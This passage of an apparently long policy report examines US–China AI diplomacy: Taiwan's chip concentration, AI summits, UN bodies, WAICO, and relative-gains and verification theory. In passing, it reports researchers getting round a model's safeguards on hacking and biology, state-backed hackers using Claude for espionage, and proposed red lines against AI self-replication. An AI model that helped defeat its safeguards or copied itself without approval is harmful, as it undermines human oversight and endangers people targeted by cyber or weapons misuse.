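| Packaging of the finished chip | TSMC | Taiwan | Arizona, from early 2028 |

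According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, nearly the whole world supply of AI chips goes through TSMC. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* estimates that factories in Taiwan make about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, the type that does the calculating. Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, puts TSMC's share at more than 90 per cent. Taiwan's share will fall below TSMC's as the company's Arizona factories produce more.

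Huawei is the main exception. In May 2020 the US government announced that manufacturers using American equipment would need a licence to make Huawei's chips, and TSMC stopped supplying the company that September. Huawei now relies on a separate manufacturing chain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounted for about 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025.

### What Arizona has changed

TSMC announced its first Arizona factory on the day in 2020 that Washington announced the Huawei rule. The factory has been producing 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). A second building is complete, but TSMC does not expect volume production of 3-nanometre chips there until the second half of 2027. A third should make more advanced chips by the end of the decade. TSMC began building a fifth on 4 December 2026 without giving a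 production date. Trump said at the ceremony that the company was investing $365 billion in Arizona, and TSMC corrected the figure to $265 billion.

Packaging is the larger gap. In July 2026, *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (Tom's Hardware) reported that TSMC was sending all its Arizona chips to Taiwan for packaging. The American company Amkor plans to start packaging in Arizona in early 2028, helped by a $1.5 billion advance payment from Nvidia (Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*). TSMC's packaging plant there should open before 2029. Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico, mainly for its own products. Until the new plants open, a blockade of Taiwan would also cut off the supply of most AI chips made in Arizona.

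Taiwan will probably keep most of TSMC's advanced chipmaking even after the company finishes the plants it has announced in Arizona. About 30 per cent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips will then be in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. American officials want domestic factories to meet 40 per cent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term, according to the Stimson Center. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has gone further and said he wants to bring 40 per cent of Taiwan's entire chip supply chain to the United States, The Hilltop (2026) reported. Taiwan's government called a shift of that size "impossible". Its economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said the United States would never have as many plants as Taiwan, where TSMC plans 16, according to *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled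 by US* (2026).

### How the factories tie AI talks to Taiwan

A limit on computing power is partly a rule about what Taiwanese factories may produce and for whom. AI chips are easiest to count where they are made, because one company, TSMC, handles almost all of them. Once the chips leave the factory, anyone counting them has to guess. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. No government could enforce a cap with a margin of error that wide, so negotiators would want TSMC's records. Beijing would object to any role for Taiwan that made it look like a separate country.

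Chip controls also change what Beijing could gain or lose by using force against Taiwan. If China bought its best chips from TSMC, a war would cut off that supply. Each control that stops Chinese companies from buying or renting those chips reduces that loss, and makes seizing the factories more attractive if they could be kept running. The effect is limited for now because China still uses many TSMC chips. Epoch AI's middle estimate is 660,000 smuggled chips, which would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

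The third connection is diplomatic and would exist even if Taiwan made no chips. An arms sale or high-level visit to Taiwan can lead Beijing to suspend talks on unrelated subjects, as happened after Pelosi's visit in 2022.

### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the phrase "silicon shield" in a 2001 book. He argued that Taiwan's electronics industry protected the island, because a war would damage China's economy and give the United States a strong reason to intervene. DW, the German broadcaster, notes that the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan also makes it a chokepoint for the rest of the world. Critics of the theory think this concentration also makes the island more valuable to seize.

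American policy weakens the shield by reducing both countries' stake in keeping Taiwan's factories open, China's through export controls and America's through the plants in Arizona. Neither change is close to complete. The Stimson Center expects most advanced chips to come from Taiwan for the foreseeable future and doubts that American plants will do much to reduce the island's strategic advantages. Chinese factories also still need Taiwanese chips for cars, phones and other ordinary goods that the AI controls do not cover.

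The historian Niall Ferguson thinks the American lead in AI has made Taiwan's chip factories a reason for China to act soon. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, June 2026), he compared the period after Anthropic announced Mythos to 1945–1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He cited Anthropic's forecast that, with tighter controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. He argued that Xi could reasonably fear a crippling cyberattack and decide to act before the gap grew.

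Ferguson thinks China could do this without an invasion. Drawing on the scholar Eyck Freymann, he suggests that China might claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the United States to resist. If that led to political control of TSMC, Beijing would have the chips it lacks. He also thinks the war with Iran has left the United States short of munitions and so less able to deter China. He expects a crisis sooner than most experts do, and his remedy is a détente that includes arms control for AI.

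Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave Taiwan's chip factories "not operable" because they depend on constant supplies of foreign chemicals, spare parts and software. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris had proposed in *Broken Nest* (2021) that Taiwan threaten to destroy the factories itself if China invaded. Ferguson answers that such threats "ring hollow" because America's own lead depends on the same factories.

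This answer is only partly convincing. If China had already seized the factories and cut off American customers, the United States would lose little more by disabling them. Ferguson's argument is stronger for the customs scenario, in which the factories would still be running and supplying Nvidia. Washington would then lose a great deal by destroying them or stopping ASML from servicing their machines, and Beijing could tighten its control gradually. But TSMC would still need foreign suppliers and designs, so Beijing could not easily redirect production to Chinese companies without provoking a cut-off.

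China might also want to shut down Taiwan's chip factories, rather than use them, to deprive the United States of new chips. The benefit would come slowly, because American companies would keep the chips they already had. Suppose the American lead were 11 to 1, the American total stopped growing and China's doubled every year. China would need about three and a half years to catch up, while a war would harm it from the first day. Cutting off the American supply is therefore a weak reason to attack, though it might matter more to a government that had decided to fight for other reasons.

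Another reply is that Beijing's aims have little to do with chips. The People's Republic has claimed Taiwan since 1949 and shelled islands held by Taiwan's government in 1954 and 1958, about three decades before Morris Chang founded TSMC, so chips did not start the dispute. Ferguson's argument about timing could still be right, but this history suggests that a deal on AI or a new factory in Arizona would not remove the main cause of the danger.

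Ferguson's historical comparison only partly supports his argument. The Soviet Union responded to the American nuclear monopoly mainly by building its own bomb, and China is also building its own chip industry. The Soviets did blockade West Berlin in 1948, while they were still behind, which shows that a weaker power may take such a risk. But the immediate trigger was a new currency in western Germany, not fear of the bomb. In the six months after Ferguson wrote, Xi met Trump twice and asked for closer coordination on AI. This is some evidence against an imminent move against Taiwan, though a government planning one would also have reason to keep talking.

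### Taiwan at the 2026 summits

In Beijing in May, Xi told Trump that Taiwan was the most important issue between their countries and that mishandling it would put relations "in great jeopardy", as reported in *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026). Trump said afterwards that he had not decided whether to approve a $14 billion package of air defence weapons for the island. The package would exceed the record of $11 billion set in December 2025.

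Trump remained noncommittal about the arms sale. In June he said "We're looking at that" and added that he would always talk to Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, according to the Taipei Times' *Washington still considering arms sale, Trump says* (2026). Sitting American presidents have avoided such conversations since Washington recognised Beijing in 1979. By August, hawks in Washington were urging him to approve the sale before Xi's visit. The Star's *US hawks push Trump on multibillion-dollar Taiwan arms deal* (2026) cited observers who thought he might be "miscalculating" if he used the sale to put pressure on Beijing.

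The arms package was still on hold after the September summit, which Beijing had reportedly threatened to cancel because of it. David Perdue, the American ambassador to China, told CNBC that Trump had not changed US policy on Taiwan, including the 1979 law on arms sales, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taipei official*. Even if the written policy is unchanged, a long delay gives Beijing much of what it wants.

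At Shenzhen in November, Xi asked the United States to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major setbacks. The phrase probably referred at least partly to the delay. According to Xinhua, Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwan independence. American governments have said this since the 1990s, but Beijing has sought a stronger statement that the United States opposes independence. Trump's reply still had some value to Beijing, because the State Department had removed the "does not support" wording from its fact sheet on Taiwan in February 2025.

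If Trump keeps delaying the sale to protect the summits, the AI talks will continue partly because of an unstated concession on Taiwan, which is a form of linkage even if neither government calls it that.

### Taiwan's bargain with Washington

Taiwan is not part of the US–China talks, but it has tried to keep American support through arms purchases and investment. Its defence minister said in late September that American arms sales were unchanged, according to ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026). Taiwanese officials also say that arming the island serves American interests, in effect asking Washington not to bargain over the weapons.

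The Hilltop reported that under a January 2026 trade agreement between Taiwan and the United States, Taiwanese technology companies promised $250 billion of direct investment in the United States, and the two sides agreed on another $250 billion in credit guarantees to expand chip production there. The United States set a 15 per cent tariff on most Taiwanese goods.

Taiwan has had to keep defending these terms. The US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs behind the original bargaining, and Washington turned to another law that allows duties against unfair trade practices. Its investigation covered alleged overcapacity in 16 economies, according to *美援引301條款牽動台美關稅 政院：對台美談判結果有信心* (應, 2026). In late November, after Trump proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners, Taiwan's government said it still expected to pay the agreed 15 per cent, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

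Washington may impose separate duties on chips. Vice-Premier Cheng Li-chiun said in June that Taiwan wanted it to settle tariff-free quotas for companies investing in America before imposing any, and that until then "the later the better", according to *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026), from Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社 CNA). Taipei is thus trading factories for American goodwill, although those factories will slowly reduce America's need for Taiwan. It has limited this effect by insisting that most advanced production stay in Taiwan.

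### Could an AI agreement leave Taiwan out?

Diplomats could write most kinds of AI agreement without mentioning Taiwan. Protecting such an agreement from a Taiwan crisis would be harder.

| Level of cooperation | Would the text have to deal with Taiwan? | Likely effect of a Taiwan crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Talks | No | Beijing could cancel the next round |
| 2. Channel for warnings | No, with careful wording | Alerts could continue if duty officers already had permission |
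| 3. Exchange of testing methods | No | Meetings could stop, but each side would keep what it had learned |
| 4. Matching commitments without inspection | No, if they cover each side's own developers | Each government could keep its own rule in force |
| 5. Verified limits | Not for checks at declared data centres; probably for checks on total chip supply | Either side might withdraw as its chip supply changed |

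Even the lower levels of cooperation need careful wording. If each government promised to report AI incidents "within its jurisdiction", Beijing would say that this included Taiwan, and Washington could not agree. Listing American and Chinese companies would avoid the problem, because each government would report on the companies on its own list wherever their computers were. The same lists would work for a promise to test new models before release.

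The difficulty begins within the fifth level, when inspectors have to look for undeclared chips. If China and the United States each opened their known data centres, inspectors could count every chip inside, but they would need production records to discover that, say, another 200,000 had gone elsewhere. Washington could supply sales records from Nvidia and other American designers without involving Taipei. China would then have to trust records from its rival's companies, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. TSMC's records would be a useful independent check on the American figures, though not on Huawei's current production.

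There is a precedent for inspecting Taiwan without recognising it as a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency has continued to inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities since Beijing took over China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, under an arrangement that also involves the United States. Beijing has tolerated these inspections, probably because it does not want Taiwan to build a bomb. It might accept a similar arrangement for chips if the inspections also limited American computing power, but one that only helped Washington enforce its export controls would have little appeal.

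Even carefully worded limits would depend on Taiwan's factories. A cap that seemed fair while TSMC was supplying American companies could seem unfair after a blockade, when the United States might be unable to replace old chips and China could still buy from Huawei. Negotiators could require a review if either side's supply fell sharply, without saying where the chips came from, but both governments would know the clause was about Taiwan.

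## International forums as a way round stalled bilateral talks, 2023–2026

Between the AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 and the new dialogue of September 2026, American and Chinese officials still met at AI summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and at the United Nations (UN). These meetings have so far been a poor substitute for direct talks. The two governments endorsed some of the same general principles, but the plan for a warning channel and the promises about nuclear and military AI came from direct talks. A quarrel over Taiwan or chips would do much less harm to AI cooperation if international meetings could replace direct talks.

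Forums could still help. A president who would be attacked for signing a deal with a rival may be able to sign the same text alongside dozens of other countries. Scientists can give both governments the same facts, and a neutral host means neither government has to invite the other. Smaller countries, which would suffer from an AI disaster they did nothing to cause, can press both to act.

### Who signed at the AI summits

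Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China despite objections from some British politicians. The United States and China both signed the summit's declaration, which said that many AI risks were "inherently international in nature", as quoted in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), a Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) commentary by the centre's head. The two countries have since jointly signed only one of the three main government statements from later summits.

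| Summit | Main government text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on frontier AI risks; 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement on risk thresholds; 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Attended but did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; about 60 countries | Refused | Signed |
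| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on secure and trustworthy AI; 86 countries | Signed | Signed |

The Seoul statement was the most specific of the four. Ministers agreed to work out the point at which a model would be too dangerous without further safeguards, for instance because it could help someone make a chemical weapon. China did not join the statement. In Paris, the new Trump administration refused to sign. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and warned other countries against technology deals with authoritarian governments. Britain also refused, partly because it thought the text contained too little on national security, so rivalry with China is at most part of the explanation for the refusals.

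The United States and China again endorsed a common text, the New Delhi declaration, three months before their presidents agreed in principle to new AI talks. But the declaration contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The American delegation endorsed it while rejecting global governance of AI at the same summit.

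The Paris summit in early 2025 is weak support for the idea that international forums provide political cover. Cover helps a government that wants to cooperate but fears criticism at home. The Trump administration did not want to cooperate on AI safety at the time, either bilaterally or in a forum, so the summit could not make up for the missing bilateral talks.

Companies went further than governments in Seoul. Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu, promised to publish plans for handling severe risks and not to deploy a model if they could not keep those risks within limits they had set. It was a rare case of American and Chinese developers making the same specific promise. Eight months later Washington put Zhipu on its export blacklist, saying the company was helping to modernise China's military. The shared safety commitment did little to soften the dispute over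 technology, though it had never been meant to protect Zhipu from export controls.

International forums have a worse record on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of conferences on it. In The Hague in 2023, both the United States and China endorsed a call for responsible use. The next year in Seoul, the United States endorsed a more detailed text, but China did not. When the conference met in Spain in February 2026, neither country endorsed the resulting text. Nine months later, Bessent reported a spoken agreement on military AI, which is vague but still more than either government agreed to at that year's conference.

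### Two UN resolutions and a panel of scientists

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution calling for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. In July it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries to build and use the technology. Each government supported the other's resolution, and both passed without a vote. This resembles the mutually beneficial linkage that Tollison and Willett described, since Washington got language on safety and Beijing got language on development. However, neither gave up much, because the resolutions are not binding and leave out military AI.

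The Assembly also agreed in August 2025 to set up a scientific panel and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The US position was hardening, and that September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

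The panel includes scientists from both countries, and its co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's first report, presented in July. The report found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. It also found that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence.

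That choice makes it easier for Washington and Beijing to accept the findings, but it also leaves them free to draw opposite conclusions. A government that reads about rapid progress might slow its companies down or tell them to hurry. The speed of progress is another difficulty, because at the rate the panel describes, the tasks would become roughly three to eight times larger in the year between two reports.

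Some evidence suggests that shared science has influenced Chinese officials. Bengio also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit and sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. At a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants noted that these categories appear in Chinese AI law and guide later work on tracking risks. This is the best example here of an international process affecting policy in either country. The evidence rests on remarks by unnamed experts, and Chinese lawmakers could have arrived at such broad categories on their own. Even so, officials who sort accidents in the same way would find it easier to agree on which ones to report through the incident channel.

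### What happened in Geneva in July 2026

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The UN invited all 193 member states, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. More than 60 ministers came. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The main written outcome was a summary by the co-chairs, the Salvadoran and Estonian ambassadors to the UN. It called for more investment in computing power and skills in developing countries and for more knowledge sharing.

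A summary is easier to produce than a treaty because no government has to agree to every line, but for the same reason it does not commit anyone. The Dialogue was meant as a place for discussion, so it is better judged by whether it helped American and Chinese officials discuss dangers they could not discuss directly than by whether it produced limits. A two-day meeting with more than 3,000 participants was a poor setting for that, because an official is unlikely to describe a weakness in an American model, or a break-in at a Chinese power company, in front of so many people.

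The preparations for the Dialogue also give reason to doubt that other countries will press Washington and Beijing to make AI safer. In more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, most groups of companies, researchers and campaigners ranked safety first, but governments ranked building their own capacity first. Countries with few advanced chips have good reason to want access before restrictions, so they may push the two powers to share more AI rather than to slow down or test it more thoroughly. They also have little leverage because, by the panel's figures, they together have only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest systems.

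The Dialogue is due to meet in New York in May 2027, and its mandate does not yet extend beyond that session, whereas the panel's mandate runs for three years. Participants in the discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific problem, such as responding to incidents involving open models. If they are right, the UN can extend a bilateral agreement to other countries but cannot replace one.

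### China's new organisation

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced a thirteen-point plan for global AI governance and proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to the Carnegie Endowment. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

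The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has a decision-making council, a secretariat and a permanent headquarters in Shanghai. It was still settling its leadership in August, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European office that follows standards work in China. Its three priorities are training and technical help for developing countries, matching AI suppliers with customers, and supporting the UN. None of these would require Beijing to limit a Chinese model or test it jointly with Americans.

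WAICO is independent of the UN, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) points out, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. In a speech the next day, he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Any state may join WAICO, but neither the United States nor any other member of the G7 group of rich democracies has done so.

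Ten of WAICO's 29 founding members were African, and three more African countries joined within weeks, so some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were wrong to say it had few African members. They may also have been too harsh in calling it an "optics exercise". China has offered 5,000 training places through groups such as the African Union, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), and its cheap open models are already popular. A country that wants to use AI soon might find the training and models more valuable than a statement about extreme risks.

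WAICO does little for cooperation with Washington. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, argues that China's support for each state's sovereignty over its networks means in practice accepting government control of information. Chatham House notes that when Xi calls for AI to remain under human control, this effectively means control by Communist Party bodies. The two presidents can therefore both endorse "human control" and still disagree about who should exercise it.

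### The rival American coalition

The United States started its own group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after a second summit in Washington in June 2026. The participants quoted by Tanner and colleagues worried that WAICO and Pax Silica together would divide AI governance into two blocs.

Countries have not fully split between WAICO and Pax Silica. Kazakhstan belongs to both, and Thailand's prime minister attended the Shanghai conference although Thailand was not among the 37 countries that had signed the WAICO agreement by August. *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* (Shkurti Özdemir, 2026) argues that countries are trying to manage their dependence on different suppliers instead of choosing a side. Businesses in some countries already combine American and Chinese models.

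Countries that buy AI from both the United States and China could become a more useful source of pressure. A bank that runs an American model and a Chinese one would want to compare their safety tests, so its regulator might ask both suppliers to use the same test. Neither supplier would have to trust the other's government. There is little sign of this yet, and a small market might lose access to the models if its regulator asked for too much.

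The objection that forums become another place for rivalry is therefore largely right about these two organisations, but less persuasive as a claim about all forums. In November 2026 China hosted the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) group, which includes the United States. Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the preparatory talks, said that members had reached a consensus on the safe use of AI (Stan 2026, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says*). Two days later Trump told the leaders' meeting that he opposed global AI regulation, EconoTimes reported. The members had reached a common position despite the rivalry, but it was too general to prevent the two presidents from disagreeing over rules.

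### The network of safety institutes

A network of government laboratories might offer a way round a political dispute, because exchanging testing methods requires specialists more than presidents. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, but China was not a member. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They have since tested models together in several languages and compared their results.

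Beijing had no obvious candidate to send at the time. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to the safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment found that year that the association's main function was to represent China abroad. In Chinese it is called a research network, and it brings together existing universities and laboratories, some of which run their own model tests.

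The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. An exchange between the two bodies could therefore repeat the mismatch between delegations at the 2024 Geneva talks. Beijing could avoid that by sending specialists from the association's member laboratories.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. Kevin Werbach, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that the Trump administration has narrowed the American institute's work to cybersecurity and keeping AI systems aligned with their developers' intentions (Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*). These are the subjects on which both governments have most reason to fear a disaster. But hacking tests in particular have military value, and Werbach doubts that either country will give up the ability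 to use AI for cyberattacks. American officials share tests with Britain because they don't see a threat in an ally learning about hacking. China would still be a potential threat if it belonged to the same multilateral network.

China has tried other venues. In July 2026, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide, at a UN conference in Geneva, to pool their methods of evaluating AI models. American specialists could join without their government having to admit China to its own network. They would probably have to start with less sensitive subjects, such as how often a model makes mistakes or how well it follows instructions in different languages.

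### Scientists and former officials

Track II dialogues, unofficial talks between experts or former officials, continued when official talks stopped. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading scientists from China and Western countries since October 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping to design weapons of mass destruction. The participants went further than either government had, partly because they did not have to enforce what they signed.

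The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue deals with AI and national security. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who had taken part in such unofficial talks for seven years, discussed them in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded alongside a UN conference on AI and security. The conversation also covered the prospects for new government talks. These dialogues give a future official delegation people who already know the other side's vocabulary and objections, much like the meetings that nuclear security experts still hold outside Beijing.

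It is harder to show that unofficial contacts changed a government's decision. Henry Kissinger met Xi in Beijing in July 2023. That October, he and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison publicly urged Biden and Xi to start discussing AI when they met the next month, and the presidents did. Kissinger had unusual access to both governments, and the recommendation reached people who could act on it. But American officials had their own reasons to raise AI, so Kissinger may have encouraged a decision they were already close to making.

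A neutral host can be more useful when the visiting envoys have authority, as Kerry and Xie did when they met at the 2022 UN climate conference in Egypt while China had suspended bilateral climate talks. The two countries have no similar pair of AI envoys who know each other well and attend the same conferences every year. Appointing them would cost little, and they could meet at those conferences if either government cancelled a bilateral round.

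### What forums and direct talks have delivered

| Level of cooperation | International forums | Direct talks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Talks | Four summits and the UN Dialogue | Geneva in 2024; the Super Intelligence Dialogue from September 2026 |
| 2. Channel for warnings | None between the two governments | Agreed in September 2026, but neither government has announced that it works |
| 3. Exchange of testing methods | Shared scientific reports; joint tests by institutes, without China | Planned, according to Bessent |
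| 4. Matching commitments without inspection | General declarations; promises by companies in Seoul | The Lima statement on nuclear weapons; a spoken agreement on military AI, according to Bessent |
| 5. Verified limits | None | None |

Neither column contains much. Direct talks have an advantage at the second and fourth levels, where the two governments must accept a specific duty to each other. Forums have done better at providing shared scientific evidence, which does not require either government to approve every meeting.

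The Geneva Centre for Security Policy calls international efforts so far "mostly disjointed and reactive" and supports a proposal for a light global agreement on extreme AI risks, under which governments would share definitions of those risks, minimum safeguards and plans for responding together. The definitions would be the easiest part to use soon, because the US–China incident channel still lacks a public threshold for an alert. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, already has a system for classifying AI incidents. The United States and China could adapt it without either appearing to accept the other's wording.

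Forums may have helped most by giving the presidents a reason to travel. A leader already attending a summit can see a rival without making a special visit that might look like a concession. Biden and Xi met in Bali just before a G20 summit, and in Woodside and Lima during APEC summits. Trump and Xi met in Busan on the eve of the 2025 APEC summit, though Trump then skipped the leaders' meeting. Their Shenzhen meeting also took place during APEC.

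International forums helped produce the decision at Woodside to begin AI talks and the Lima statement. The incident channel came instead from Xi's state visit to Washington. If relations worsen and state visits stop, the presidents can still meet at short notice at the annual G20 and APEC summits, provided both want to.

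## The argument over whether AI risk can be separated from rivalry

On 12 June 2026 the US government used an export control to deal with a safety problem. Three days earlier Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards against dangerous requests about hacking and biology. Researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way round the safeguards. The government restricted foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public altogether. By mid-July, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, the government had lifted the restrictions on Fable but still limited the stronger Mythos 5 to approved American users. The models were both dangerous and valuable, and the order kept them from criminals abroad as well as Chinese companies, so it would have looked much the same whether its purpose was safety or competition with China.

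The case against separating AI risk from rivalry is that armies, companies and spies can all use the same models, so anything that helps or restrains a rival's AI developers also affects its armed forces and spies. Programmers use Claude to write software, and according to press reports quoted by Ferguson, the American military used it alongside targeting software in the war with Iran. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Dodge and Hochberg also point out that the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign.

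### When the rival gains more

The American political scientist Joseph Grieco explained in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) why a state might refuse an agreement that benefits it. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to worry that a partner will use today's gains against it later. Grieco put the value of an agreement to a state as:

value = own gain − k × (rival's gain − own gain)

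The coefficient k measures how much a state minds the other side gaining more than it does. It is above zero even between allies, and larger between enemies. Suppose an agreement on AI would bring the United States a gain of 5 and China a gain of 8. The gap is 3, so the agreement is worth 5 − 3k to the United States, which is 2 if k is 1 and −1 if k is 2. The United States refuses once k exceeds 5/3, because the agreement's value to it is then negative.

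Détente helps in this example because it lowers k. It would make no difference if the two sides gained equally, because the second term would be zero. But neither government knows how much each side would gain from an AI agreement. If each believes it would gain 5 and the other 8, both may refuse, even if each would really gain 6.5.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, objected that Grieco had ignored what happens without an agreement. A threatened country will join an alliance that benefits its partner more if the alternative is destruction. If AI accidents would leave both countries 3 worse off than today without an agreement, refusing is worth −3 to Washington instead of 0, and it should accept for any k below 8/3. A shared danger can thus make an agreement possible without any improvement in relations. Lieshout also showed that the formula is less strict than Grieco's own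 summary that states turn down agreements that benefit their partners more. If a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, the formula gives 0.5, so the state accepts.

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) argued that states' concern about a partner gaining more than they do is a serious obstacle to cooperation mainly when there are only two competitors. When there are many, a country that falls slightly behind its partner still pulls ahead of everyone outside the agreement. The second case hardly applies to AI, where the United States and China are far ahead of the rest. But Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less when the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by cheating, whatever the other does. A cap on computing power is a prisoner's dilemma, because whoever secretly trains a larger model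 gets ahead, but safety testing usually is not, because each government has its own reasons to require it.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the concern with relative gains to the constraints that states face. In his model, states want only to do well themselves, but they worry about a rival's gains if the rival could use them to its advantage in a war. If he is right, the same two governments should be more concerned with relative gains on some subjects than on others at any given time. Their concern would be high for software that picks targets and low for rules that protect children from chatbots.

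In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), a joint exchange with both critics, Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions had avoided the argument and that Powell had left out other reasons to care about gaps in gains. A more recent essay, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), goes further than Grieco, arguing that states bargain over things they can divide, so a better deal for one is always a worse deal for the other. This describes a dispute over chips or territory well, but not the danger of a runaway AI system, because two countries that both avoid a disaster have not taken anything from each other.

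### Why checking dual-use technology exposes secrets

Even an agreement both sides want may be impossible to verify. Almost all military technology has some civilian use, yet states have limited missiles and warships. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, to explain why some are harder to limit than others.

They concluded that two features of a technology matter most. One is how easily an observer can tell its military use from its civilian use. If the two look alike, inspectors have to get close. The other is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. If they use it widely, inspectors who get close will learn about much more than the agreement covers.

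| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: states agreed limits and had several ways to check them | Warships and aircraft: states agreed limits, but relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: states agreed limits with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite and cyber weapons: states agreed almost no limits |

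The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors, because heavy guns and armour made battleships easy to identify. Nuclear plants did need inspectors, because the same equipment can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Governments let inspectors in because a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviets would use inspections to steal nuclear know-how, but they did not mention any risk to other military secrets.

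In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a full ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some systems built for other purposes could also attack satellites. Inspecting those systems might have settled the question, but it would also have shown Soviet officials some of the most sensitive American technology. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for cases like this, where weapons are hard to identify and inspections expose secrets, and they expect AI to be one. An inspector would need access to the inner workings of an AI system to learn whether it had a military purpose, and that access could expose many other military and commercial systems.

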